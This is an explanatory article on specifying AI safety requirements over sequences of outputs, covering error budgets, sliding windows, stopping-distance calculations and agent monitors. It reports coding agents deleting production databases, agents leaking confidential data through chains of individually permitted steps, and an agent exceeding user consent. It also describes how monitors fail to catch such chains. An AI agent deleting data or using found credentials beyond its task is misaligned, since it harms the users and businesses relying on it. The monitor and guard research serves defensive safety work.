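# Specifying AI safety over sequences of outputs rather than single outputs

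## Why safety requirements are set on sequences

A safety requirement for an AI system is a statement of what the system must not do, precise enough for someone to check. The simplest kind applies to each output (one response of the system) on its own. But many AI systems produce a stream of outputs, or work through a long task one action at a time, and then the harm often depends on how the outputs follow one another. Some errors do damage only if they repeat within a short time, while others do all their damage at once. A series of outputs can also cause harm even though each one is acceptable on its own. To cover all three cases, a requirement has to apply to sequences, and whoever writes it has to decide how long the sequences should be and how many errors to allow in each.

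*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets a requirement on sequences of outputs for a self-driving car that must stop when somebody is on a crossing. A camera near the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws a box around every pedestrian it finds. A frame is one image together with the network's output for it, and a miss is a frame in which the network fails to find a pedestrian who is there. The requirement is that the network should not miss the same pedestrian in more than 1 of 5 frames.

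The researchers, who work at Bosch and the University of York, give two reasons for tolerating the one miss. Computing power in the car is limited, so the network may not identify every object in every frame. The component that receives the detections also ignores changes that last only a single frame, so missing a pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second has no effect on the rest of the car. At 60 kilometres an hour, the speed in their scenario, the car travels a little over half a metre in that time, and it has to decide whether to stop when it is 50 metres from the crossing. They give no calculation for the number five.

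A window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs, such as five consecutive frames. A sliding window moves forward one output at a time, so frames 1 to 5 form one window and frames 2 to 6 the next. The error budget is the number or share of errors that a requirement allows within a window, a task or a period of use. It can also take other forms, such as a cap on consecutive errors. Here it is one miss per window if the requirement applies to every run of five frames, which is the reading that best fits the paper's reasoning. An encounter is a stretch of operation in which a given object is present and the system has to detect it, such as the three seconds in which the car approaches a particular pedestrian. Those three seconds contain 90 frames and 86 sliding windows, and the requirement has to hold in every window.

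No known detector could meet a requirement of no misses, although such a requirement would be easier to write. Perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), partly because cameras cannot see everything and partly because the methods are statistical. Designers therefore weigh the cost of collecting more training data against the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the system, for example with a component that ignores single-frame changes.

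Nobody knows how far the network of Gauerhof and colleagues was from meeting the 1-in-5 requirement. They measured a log-average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. This metric averages the share of missed pedestrians over several false-alarm rates and treats each image separately. Their video data would have let them follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, but they had no processing pipeline for this and left testing the requirement to future work.

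### From a miss rate to a broken window

A miss rate for single images does not translate directly into a rate of broken windows. The simplest bridge between the two is the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that the probability of an error does not depend on whether other outputs were wrong. If each frame is a miss with probability p, and the misses are independent, the number of misses in n frames follows the binomial distribution:

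P(exactly k misses in n frames) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n frames are misses. If a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the chance of no miss in a window of five frames is 0.9⁵, or 0.590. The chance of exactly one miss is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.328, because the miss can fall in any of the five frames. The chance of two or more misses is the remaining 0.081, so this network breaks the requirement in about one window out of twelve.

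At a miss rate of 1%, the same calculation gives about one broken window in a thousand. This tenfold drop in the miss rate makes broken windows about eighty times rarer, because a window breaks only when it contains at least two misses. A network that misses one frame in five on average still violates the "1 in 5" requirement in 26% of windows.

Errors on neighboring video frames are unlikely to be independent, however. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and whatever hid the pedestrian in one probably hides the pedestrian in the next. The results of Gauerhof and colleagues also suggest that errors are not independent, since the miss rate for pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall was 8% with a clear view and 26% when something hid more than three quarters of the person. Errors that occur together more often than independent errors would are called clustered,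 and they can make the calculation badly wrong. If a network with a 1% miss rate made all its misses in long unbroken runs, about 1% of windows would contain two or more misses, ten times the binomial figure.

### When one error is enough

All of this arithmetic depends on a single miss being harmless. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the live database,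 and a single call to Railway's programming interface cut off Crane's access to both the database and its backups.

A step is one action of an agent, such as a single tool call. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production data. For a step like that, an error budget of 1 in 5, or 1 in 5,000, would be absurd. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote afterward that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025), which amounts to an error budget of zero.

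Yet the PocketOS deletion did its damage only because of how Railway's system worked at the time. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, as Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. The agent used the API, with an access token it had found on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway later recovered the data and then changed the API to match the dashboard, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May.

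The same call today could be reversed within 48 hours. Abdelwahab's conclusion that the problem cannot recur is a little strong, because somebody still has to notice the deletion in time, and a business may be at a standstill until its database is restored. But Railway has made mistaken deletions more tolerable without making any agent more careful, which is roughly what the component behind the pedestrian detector does for missed frames. Nobody can therefore sort errors into tolerable and intolerable by looking at the AI system alone, because the answer also depends on how the rest of the system handles them.

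### When no step is wrong by itself

Other harm does not come from any single error. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to somebody outside the organisation. Reading files, writing summaries and sending emails are all part of the agent's job, but together these three steps leak data. The harm is a property of the trajectory, the whole ordered record of an agent's steps and observations in one task. Such harm can occur without an attacker. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark built entirely from tasks with harmless instructions and honest tools, has a checker judge the whole trajectory and identify the risky steps in it.

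Anyone who knew what the agent had read before could see that the email was the wrong step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses this dependence on history to distinguish two kinds of violation. A violation is local if the call alone reveals it, for example because it would send something to a recipient whom the rules exclude. It is cumulative if it can be recognised only by relating the call to earlier events, as when the file about to leave the company derives from raw invoice records. Whether a step looks innocent therefore depends on how much history the checker has. The usual checker is a monitor, a program that reads outputs as they occur and reports whether a requirement is broken or about to be. A monitor needs memory to catch cumulative violations, and in the paper's proposed design it returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete.

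An experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori gives some idea of how many violations a monitor without memory misses. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and had a second language model judge each step without seeing the earlier ones. On 72 test runs, the judge caught 53% of those that ended in a violation and raised a false alarm on 38% of the safe ones. Their own monitor, which tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen and the most powerful tool it has used, caught 95% with false alarms on 12%. The comparison favours their monitor because they labelled the runs with much the same rules that it applies, and those rules cannot detect whether private details were removed from an email before it was sent.

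The other experiment has less of this weakness because it compares an agent's conduct under different guards. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that an agent built on an open-weights model went beyond what the user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took account of how the actions combined eliminated the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, resisted every kind of combined violation the researchers tried.

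### What makes a requirement checkable

Missed frames, a deleted database and a leak in three steps look like very different things to write rules about. A definition from 1985 covers all of them. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states; if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever. A property is a set of such sequences, namely those that conform to the rule. It is a safety property if every sequence that breaks the rule does so within some finite prefix, an opening stretch after which no continuation can put things right. In symbols, P is a safety property if

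for every σ not in P there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ is not in P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite continuation. The "bad thing", as they call it, can be anything at all so long as it happens at an identifiable point and is irremediable.

The pedestrian requirement fits this definition if outputs replace states. If the network detects the pedestrian in frames 1, 3 and 4 but misses in frames 2 and 5, the requirement is broken at frame 5, and perfect detection afterwards cannot change that. For an agent that must never delete a production database, the sequence that breaks the requirement ends at the deletion. A rule about single outputs is therefore also a rule about sequences, with a window of one output and no violations allowed. The data leak also occurs at an identifiable point, when the email is sent, although seeing why requires looking back several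 steps.

A limit on a long-run average is not a safety property. Suppose the requirement is that, as the number of frames grows without end, the share of misses settles at one fifth or less. If the network misses a pedestrian in 1,000 consecutive frames, it fails for about 33 seconds at 30 frames a second. But if it gets the next 4,000 frames right, which takes a little over two minutes, the share is back to exactly one fifth, and if it never errs again, the share falls towards zero. The share can recover in the same way after a million misses, so a monitor could never report that the network has broken the requirement. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies it. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that a server's average response time behaves similarly, since after any prefix the average can still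 end up at zero or at infinity, depending on what comes next.

A finite window removes the difficulty. "At most 1,000 misses in any 5,000 consecutive frames" is a safety property, because the 1,001st miss inside a window violates it whatever happens later. It is still a bad requirement for a car, because it permits those 33 seconds of blindness. A safety property, in the technical sense, guarantees only that a breach will show at a definite moment. Whether that moment comes early enough depends on the length of the window, which has to be based on how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. Deadlines work in the same way. "The network will eventually detect the pedestrian" is a liveness property, which no recording of a drive could refute. Gauerhof and colleagues instead require detection when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, which a recording can refute.

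Some rules about AI agents fall outside the definition. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that arranges meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose it offers different slots depending on whether a busy hour is an ordinary meeting or a confidential job interview. Every message and every trajectory is acceptable on its own, since each offers only slots that are free. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with the same free hours but different reasons for the busy ones. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will not detect any violation of this kind, however good the model inside it.

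## Deciding which errors can be tolerated, and for how long

A requirement should set a budget for an error only if something downstream absorbs the error, somebody can undo its effects, and no adversary can choose when it occurs. If any of these conditions fails, the requirement should prohibit the error in every output.

Whether a component absorbs an error depends on the kind of error as well as on the component. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes a simple automatic braking system that acts on a predicted collision only if the prediction persists in consecutive frames for more than 0.3 seconds. A phantom object that appears for two or three frames therefore doesn't trigger the brakes, but a single missed frame could restart the count. Suppose a network processes 30 images a second and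 misses a pedestrian in every fifth frame. It meets the 1-in-5 requirement of Gauerhof and colleagues in every window, and it would do no harm in their car, where the next component ignores changes that last only one frame. But it never detects the pedestrian more than four times in a row, which takes 0.13 seconds, so in a car with the 0.3-second rule the brakes might never come on.

A car usually recovers from an error by braking harder afterwards. It can make up for half a second of lost braking only while it still has more than enough room to stop at full braking. After that, detecting the obstacle can't prevent a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated crash in which the driving software Apollo detected the obstacle only 45% of the time in the last four seconds. The rate rose to 100% about half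 a second before impact, which was too late. In other software, undoing an error depends on backups and on delays like the 48 hours that Railway now allows.

The test about adversaries matters because the components that absorb errors rely on assumptions about those errors. According to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025), safety controllers rely on perception errors being rare, short and largely uncorrelated. An attacker can fool LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, by placing specially designed objects in the road environment. In simulated highway driving without such errors, there were no collisions. When the vehicle in front vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one, and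 braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The researchers injected the errors directly rather than staging an attack, so the 27.3% figure measures the damage such an error does, not how easily an attacker could cause it.

If a car can safely tolerate half a second of missed detections even at the worst possible moment, it can also do so when an attacker causes them. But an attacker invalidates any estimate of how often the system will exceed that limit, because the estimate assumes that nobody is deliberately causing the misses. A network that fails for two seconds in one approach out of a million may be acceptable, but not if someone can trigger that failure at will.

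No learned network is guaranteed to obey a prohibition, so something outside the network has to enforce it, for instance by withholding the permission an agent would need to delete a live database. Alternatively, the system around the network can be changed until the error passes the tests for being tolerable, as Railway did with deletions.

### Does a budget license harm?

When a safety requirement allows errors, such as a network missing a pedestrian in one frame out of five, the allowance covers only errors that somebody has shown to be harmless as long as they stay below the limit. It does not excuse the manufacturer in advance for any harm that follows, though it may seem to. If a car hit a pedestrian because of a single missed frame, the crash would prove that the limit was wrong, and the manufacturer could not cite the allowance as a defence.

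This reply depends on evidence that the errors are harmless, and counting crashes is not enough to show that. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and in about half of them they distorted what the car perceived. Missed detections significantly raised the odds of a collision. A distortion they call linear drift had no significant effect on collisions, but it significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. Drift therefore reduces the margin that makes other errors tolerable, even though it would look tolerable to anyone who counted only crashes.

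### Which sequences of errors cause a crash

To show that errors below a limit are harmless, we need to know which sequences of errors lead to a crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) offer a method for working this out in *The missing link*. They wanted to fix a weakness in safety cases for self-driving cars. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its top-level claim might concern crashes per million miles, while a low-level claim might be that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, with nothing to connect the two. Salay and colleagues find the pedestrian example of Gauerhof and colleagues compelling, but think it lacks a general method for connecting the two levels.

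A hazardous misperception pattern pairs a driving scenario with sequences of misperceptions, which are frames where the output differs from the truth. In the scenario, such as waiting to turn left while another car approaches, a wrong move would end in a crash. The sequences are all those that would cause the wrong move, for instance missing the approaching car for long enough that the turn begins. A drive matches the pattern if one of these sequences occurs during the scenario. Any other misperception counts as benign in the safety case, even if a large number of them would make the car drive badly.

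The probability of a crash that matches a given pattern is then a product of three rates:

P(crash and pattern) = P(crash | scenario, sequence) × P(sequence | scenario) × P(scenario)

Engineers can measure each rate separately. For the crash rate, they simulate the scenario, inject the misperceptions and count how many drives end in a crash. For the misperception rate, they test the network on frames from the scenario, sorted by conditions that affect its perception, such as weather or crowding. The exposure rate comes from data on how often the scenario arises in traffic. When developers retrain the network, they normally need to remeasure only the misperception rate.

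The method also needs evidence that no dangerous sequence is missing from the pattern. Salay and colleagues state this as the claim that a drive through the scenario has zero probability of ending in a crash if it contains none of the listed sequences. This claim justifies tolerating the remaining errors. Evidence for it can come from analyzing how the car could fail, or from simulating many random drives and checking that every drive that ends in a crash contains one of the listed sequences.

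Adding up the bounds for all patterns, plus a residual for crashes that fit none of them, gives a bound for the whole component. For the residual, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They call the total bound a "risk budget", which developers can divide among the scenarios. Unlike an error budget, which should contain only harmless errors, a risk budget is a probability of crashing that somebody has decided to accept, so the objection about licensing harm applies more strongly to it. However, no car on the road has a crash probability of zero, and developers who use the template have to write down the probability they accept and defend it.

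### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in detail, a car stopped in the lane ahead, and Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reuse it in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. The self-driving car travels at up to 40 kilometres an hour, and its detector produces 10 frames a second. The detections go to a tracker, which records the path of each road user and predicts where they will go next. The self-driving car keeps braking until the tracker loses the stopped car, which takes 9 consecutive misses. Another 5 misses lead to a crash.

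The number 5 comes from a physical model combined with simulation. In normal operation the car brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop 4 metres short of the obstacle, a stopped car. In an emergency it can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². If the tracker loses the obstacle, the car may speed up, at up to 3.02 m/s², because the road seems clear. Salay and colleagues found that the shortest dangerous interruption in tracking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the obstacle.

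A rough calculation from the paper's figures shows why. With 19.65 metres left, a car that has been braking gently is travelling at about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 metres. If braking is interrupted for any longer, the crash is unavoidable. At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames.

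Salay and colleagues define a dangerous sequence as one with at least 14 misses in a single approach, whether or not the misses are consecutive. The error budget is therefore 13 misses per approach. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, about the time it takes to brake gently from 40 kilometres an hour. To be on the safe side, the researchers count every approach that exceeds the budget as a crash, which is stricter than necessary in some cases. For example, two separate runs of 9 misses do no harm, but they add up to 18 and so exceed the budget.

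Their figure rests on a less cautious assumption, that braking resumes as soon as the detector finds the car again. If the tracker needed three detections to reinstate the car, two more frames would pass without braking, and 12 misses would be enough for a crash. Ganiuly and colleagues observed late braking after a vehicle reappeared, which suggests that such a delay is realistic.

The researchers then estimated miss rates for a LiDAR-based detector, using recordings from a small German city. It missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is at most about 1 in 10,000. Nearly nine tenths of that figure comes from crowded scenes. The detector did slightly better in those scenes, but the researchers had too few frames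 to be sure of it.

They also assumed that the car meets the scenario once every 500 metres. Multiplying the rates gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. Several of the assumptions behind this bound are pessimistic, but the assumption that errors are independent is optimistic. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it.

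Salvi and colleagues used a simpler method with a camera-based detector and different recordings. They conservatively counted every frame in which the detector missed the car ahead as a crash, rather than waiting for the fourteenth miss. Their misperception rate of 23% would then mean a crash every 2.2 kilometres. The two detectors are not directly comparable, but applying the same method to Salay and colleagues' figures would make their bound about 700 times higher. A bound that high is safe to assert, but it is of little use for deciding whether the car may drive.

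### Deriving a window from a stopping distance

Physics can also determine how long a window should be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, discusses an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the pilot before the aircraft enters a restricted area. It confirms a sign based on the last 12 images. Pai takes this window, and the values behind it, from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*.

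The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 m/s, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft at up to 6 m/s². During the reaction time the aircraft covers 15.43 × 3, or 46.3 metres. Braking to a halt takes another 15.43² / (2 × 6), or 19.8 metres. That leaves about 19 of the 85 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The network has to detect the sign, and the system has to confirm it, within that time.

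In general, if D is the detection distance, v the speed, r the reaction time, a the deceleration and f the number of images per second, the longest window that fits is

n = f × (D/v − r − v/2a)

Pai does not state the frame rate, but the other figures suggest about ten images a second, or 12 in 1.2 seconds. Pai's system confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, so it tolerates 6 misses in any order. A seventh miss prevents confirmation. If the inferred frame rate is right, the aircraft will have used up its spare distance by the end of the window, leaving no time to collect another 12 images.

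Pai also explicitly assumes that the images contain no adversarial changes. Under the three tests, the budget of 6 misses therefore holds only if nobody tampers with the camera feed, and only for the speed, frame rate and crew used in the calculation.

### When the window no longer fits

In the following table, only one value changes at a time, and the starting point is ten images a second.

| Change | Time left for detection | Images that fit |
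|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 s | 12 |
| Taxiing at 20 knots | 4.4 s | 44 |
| Taxiing at 35 knots | 0.2 s | 2 |
| Sign visible only from 70 m | 0.25 s | 2 |
| Deceleration of 3 m/s² | none | 0 |
| Five images a second | 1.2 s | 6 |
| Automatic braking with no reaction time | 4.2 s | 42 |

Five extra knots almost eliminate the window because the aircraft reaches the sign sooner and needs longer to stop. The same holds for cars. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide which simulated collisions a car could have prevented by braking. A collision counts as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least v/(6 m/s²) + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the car's speed. That is 2.7 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour and 5 seconds at 100.

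Higher speed increases the danger more in some situations than in others. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a given probability of perception failure does more damage on the open road than at an intersection when the car is driving fast, but less when it is driving slowly. A single budget for the whole car would therefore be too strict in some places or too lax in others, which is a good reason to set a separate budget for each scenario, as Salay and colleagues do.

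The detection distance is the least reliable of the values because it depends on the scene as much as on the network. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes road tests in which a person partly hid a stop sign. At 10 miles an hour, the system first detected the sign with high confidence and then lost it. At 25 miles an hour, it detected the sign too late to keep the car safe. If a requirement uses a detection distance measured with a clear view, the window will be too long whenever the view is poor.

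Changing the frame rate changes the meaning of a window, even if the requirement stays the same. At five images a second, 12 images take 2.4 seconds, in which the aircraft travels 37 metres, about twice the distance it has to spare. A faster camera causes a different problem. At ten images a second, an obstruction that hides the sign for half a second spoils 5 images out of 12, and the remaining 7 are enough to confirm the sign. At 30 images a second, the same obstruction spoils 15 images in a row, so some windows of 12 contain no detection.

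For the stopped car, doubling the frame rate to 20 frames a second would raise the limit from 14 misses to 19, if the tracker still dropped the car after 9. But those 19 misses would last only 0.95 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for 14 misses at the original rate. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their template assumes a single frame rate, whereas a real tracker might combine a camera at 30 frames a second with a LiDAR at 10.

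Changes downstream can both loosen and tighten the requirement. If the aircraft braked by itself, without waiting for the pilot, the window could grow from 12 images to 42, but the consequences of an error would also grow. In Pai's version, the pilot still watches for signs and the system is only an additional safeguard, so its failure counts as minor. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) compares three uses of one sign detector. As an aid to a pilot who keeps full control, the detector needs design assurance level D, the lowest level considered. With cockpit warnings or automatic braking in hazardous situations, it needs level C, and for fully autonomous taxiing it needs B or A, depending on the aircraft.

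To reach level C, the researchers added a second network, built differently and trained on different data, and a monitor that blocks the output when the two networks disagree. This protects against wrong detections but causes more missed ones. They set the threshold for disagreement so that the system would still deliver an output more than 95% of the time. Whether the gaps are tolerable again depends on who or what is watching the runway during them.

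Sometimes nobody will notice that the budget has changed. Suppose the developers of the self-driving car adjust the tracker to drop a lost object after 3 misses instead of 9, perhaps to get rid of phantom obstacles sooner. The limit for the stopped car then falls from 14 misses to 8. The detector has not changed, so it will still pass every test its developers wrote for the old limit.

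## Choosing the form of the error budget

Once engineers know how many errors a system can tolerate, they have to write that limit as a rule, and the rule's form matters as much as the number. Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and an object stays in view for 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds. The detector finds the object in the first 450 frames, misses it in the next 100 and finds it in the last 450. Its miss rate is 10%, so it meets a requirement of "at most 10% misses". But it misses the object for 10 consecutive seconds, during which a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 111 metres.

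The rule "at most 2 misses in any 20 consecutive frames" also allows a 10% miss rate, but it forbids the blackout. The detector breaks the rule at the third missed frame, less than a third of a second after losing the object.

### Limits on a single stream

Let e(i) be 1 if output i is an error and 0 if it is not. A cap on consecutive errors forbids more than c errors in a row:

e(i) + e(i+1) + … + e(i+c) ≤ c, for every i

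With c = 2, the cap also catches the blackout at the third miss, but it would let a detector miss two out of every three frames indefinitely. A cap is therefore enough only if one correct output undoes all the effects of the errors before it.

The m-in-K form limits the number of errors in every sliding window of K outputs:

e(i) + e(i+1) + … + e(i+K−1) ≤ m, for every i

This rules out runs of more than m errors and keeps the long-run share of errors at or below m/K. But the ratio alone doesn't determine the requirement. "1 in any 10", "2 in any 20" and "100 in any 1,000" all allow a miss rate of 10%, but the first forbids two misses in a row and the last allows the 10-second blackout. A detector that meets "1 in any 10" also meets "2 in any 20", because every window of 20 frames is made up of two windows of 10. The reverse does not hold. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard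 Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) say that one constraint dominates another if every sequence that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A detector shown to meet the stricter rule therefore doesn't need to be tested against the weaker one.

The windows have to slide, because fixed blocks allow runs of misses twice as long as the requirement seems to permit. Suppose a tester divides the recording into fixed blocks of 20 frames and allows 2 misses in each. A detector that misses frames 19, 20, 21 and 22 passes, since each block contains only two of the misses. With sliding windows of 20 frames, it fails at frame 21, the third miss.

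Sometimes nobody can promise that every window will stay within the limit, and the requirement instead bounds the share of windows that exceed it:

(number of windows with more than m errors) / (number of windows) ≤ q

The example recording contains 981 sliding windows of 20 frames, and 115 of them (11.7%) contain more than 2 misses. If the detector instead missed 10% of frames independently, about 32% of windows would exceed that limit. With q = 15%, the detector with the 10-second blackout would pass and the one with scattered misses would fail, because a window with 3 misses counts the same as a window with 20. The share of bad windows is informative as a test result, but a safety requirement that uses it also needs a cap on consecutive errors.

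A limit on the long-run average looks only at the total:

(e(1) + e(2) + … + e(n)) / n settles at p or less as n grows

Even when the error rate is averaged over a fixed period, a limit of 10% per hour allows the detector to miss everything for six minutes in a row. An average is the right form for harm that adds up regardless of the order of the errors, such as wasted electricity or the time people spend deleting false alarms.

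A failure rate per hour is an average too, but it normally counts events such as crashes rather than single wrong outputs:

E[number of failures in T hours] / T ≤ λ

E is the expected value, the average over many repetitions. Salay and colleagues calculated a bound for hitting a stopped car of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame at 10 frames a second, which is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 126 hours. A short recording can't show whether a system meets such a limit. If a gap of more than one second counts as a failure, the example recording contains one failure in 100 seconds, but a detector that failed this way only once in 200 hours would meet a limit of 0.01 failures an hour. A limit on the failure rate also requires a definition of failure. Failure can be defined as breaking an m-in-K rule, in which case the limit sets how often the system may break that rule.

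### Where the m-in-K form comes from

The m-in-K form, which engineers now apply to neural networks, comes from real-time computing, where a late result can be as bad as a wrong one. In 1995, Hamdaoui and Ramanathan introduced "(m,k)-firm" deadlines for streams of network packets, which required at least m of any k consecutive packets to meet their deadlines. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) extended the idea to real-time systems in general. Engineers had previously distinguished hard systems, which must never miss a deadline, from soft ones, which may miss deadlines unpredictably. But most systems classed as hard could miss some deadlines, as long as they did so in a known and predictable way, and the paper used the term "weakly hard" for these.

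A typical case is a controller that reads its sensors at regular intervals and has to compute a command before the next reading. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes one that sets the throttle of a self-driving vehicle 20 times a second. It can miss at most 3 deadlines in 20. A fourth miss within that second might make the vehicle arrive late or even collide with something. Making sure the computer never misses a deadline would require faster hardware that sits idle most of the time.

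Bernat and colleagues defined four constraints, which Vreman and colleagues restate. In any window of k jobs (single runs of the task), a system may have to

- miss at most m deadlines,
- meet at least h deadlines,
- miss at most m deadlines in a row, or
- meet at least h deadlines in a row.

The first two are the same rule if h = k − m. Requiring several successes in a row is useful when a component acts only on an unbroken run of detections, as the braking system with the 0.3-second rule does. At 30 frames a second, "at least 10 consecutive detections in any 30 frames" would rule out the detector that misses every fifth frame, which "at most 1 miss in any 5" allows.

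The same notation means different things in different documents, so a requirement copied from one to another can be misread. In the (m,k)-firm convention m counts successes, while in most of the weakly-hard literature it counts misses. Lee and colleagues write (m, K) for a limit on consecutive misses, although their throttle example counts all misses. If the limit applies to consecutive misses, (3, 20) would allow a controller to repeatedly miss three deadlines and meet one, for a total of 15 misses in 20. A requirement should therefore state the rule in words.

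Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* that choosing m and K requires knowing whether the controlled system stays safe under the misses that the rule allows and whether the computer can keep to the rule. These requirements can conflict, because shorter intervals between commands usually improve control but put more load on the processor, which may then miss more deadlines. For a detector, the limit is the accuracy that the network can reach rather than the computer's capacity. If the car tolerates 2 misses in 20 and the best available network makes 4, engineers have to change the car or find a better network, since relaxing the requirement to "4 in any 20" would not enable the car to tolerate more misses.

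### Checking every allowed pattern

"At most 2 misses in any 20" allows 211 patterns within a single window: one without misses, 20 with one miss and 190 with two. A long drive allows far too many patterns to simulate them all, and simulating a sample doesn't rule out a crash under one of the others. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that covers every pattern for simple control systems.

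The user gives SAW the equations that describe how the system moves, the control law, the interval between commands, the region of safe states and the values of m and K. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart. SAW models a command that misses its deadline as zero, so the cart coasts until the next command. It searches for starting states from which the system can never leave the safe region.

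1. It divides the safe region into a grid of small cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates where the system could be one interval later, once for a met deadline and once for a missed one. The calculation deliberately overestimates the range of possible outcomes. The result is a map with arrows from each cell to every cell that the system might reach next. If any outcome lies outside the safe region, the tool marks the cell as unsafe for that case.
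3. It follows the arrows for K steps, keeping count of the misses, and considers every path with at most m of them. It discards a cell if any such path leaves the safe region.
4. It discards every cell from which some K-step path ends in a discarded cell, and repeats this until nothing changes.

From any remaining cell, the system always reaches another remaining cell in K steps without leaving the safe region. The same argument applies from that cell, so the system stays safe forever.

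One of the test systems behaves like a cart with slight friction. Its position and speed must both stay between −3 and 3, it gets a new command every 0.2 units of time, and it may miss 2 deadlines in any 5. The grid has 50 divisions for position and 50 for speed, which makes 2,500 cells. The third step leaves 1,908 cells and the fourth leaves 1,622. These 1,622 cells include every state in which position and speed both lie between −1 and 1, the starting conditions the researchers wanted to verify. The calculation took 73 seconds on a desktop computer.

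SAW proves slightly more than required. The count of misses in the third step resets to zero every K steps, as it would with fixed blocks. The cart is therefore also safe if it misses the last two deadlines of one block and the first two of the next, a run of four that the sliding-window rule forbids. This stricter test may reject some systems that are safe under the actual rule.

SAW verified the desired starting conditions for all six systems the researchers tried, taking from 5 seconds to about 12 minutes. Their earlier method found no safe starting states for five of the six, and too few for the other. A failure to verify does not prove that a system is unsafe. For one system, the proof succeeded with 100 divisions per variable but failed with 15, because coarse cells overestimate where the system might go. Finer grids need more computation, and verifying a whole self-driving car is far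 out of reach. The six systems have only one or two variables each, and a grid with 50 divisions for each of six variables would have more than 15 billion cells.

A proof over all patterns is stronger than a statistical result because it makes no assumption about which patterns are likely. If a controller misses 1% of deadlines independently, four misses in a row begin at about one step in 100 million, so a simulation of a million steps would probably not include them. If the misses cluster, or an attacker times them, such runs may be common. SAW's conclusion holds in all these cases, as long as the controller stays within its budget.

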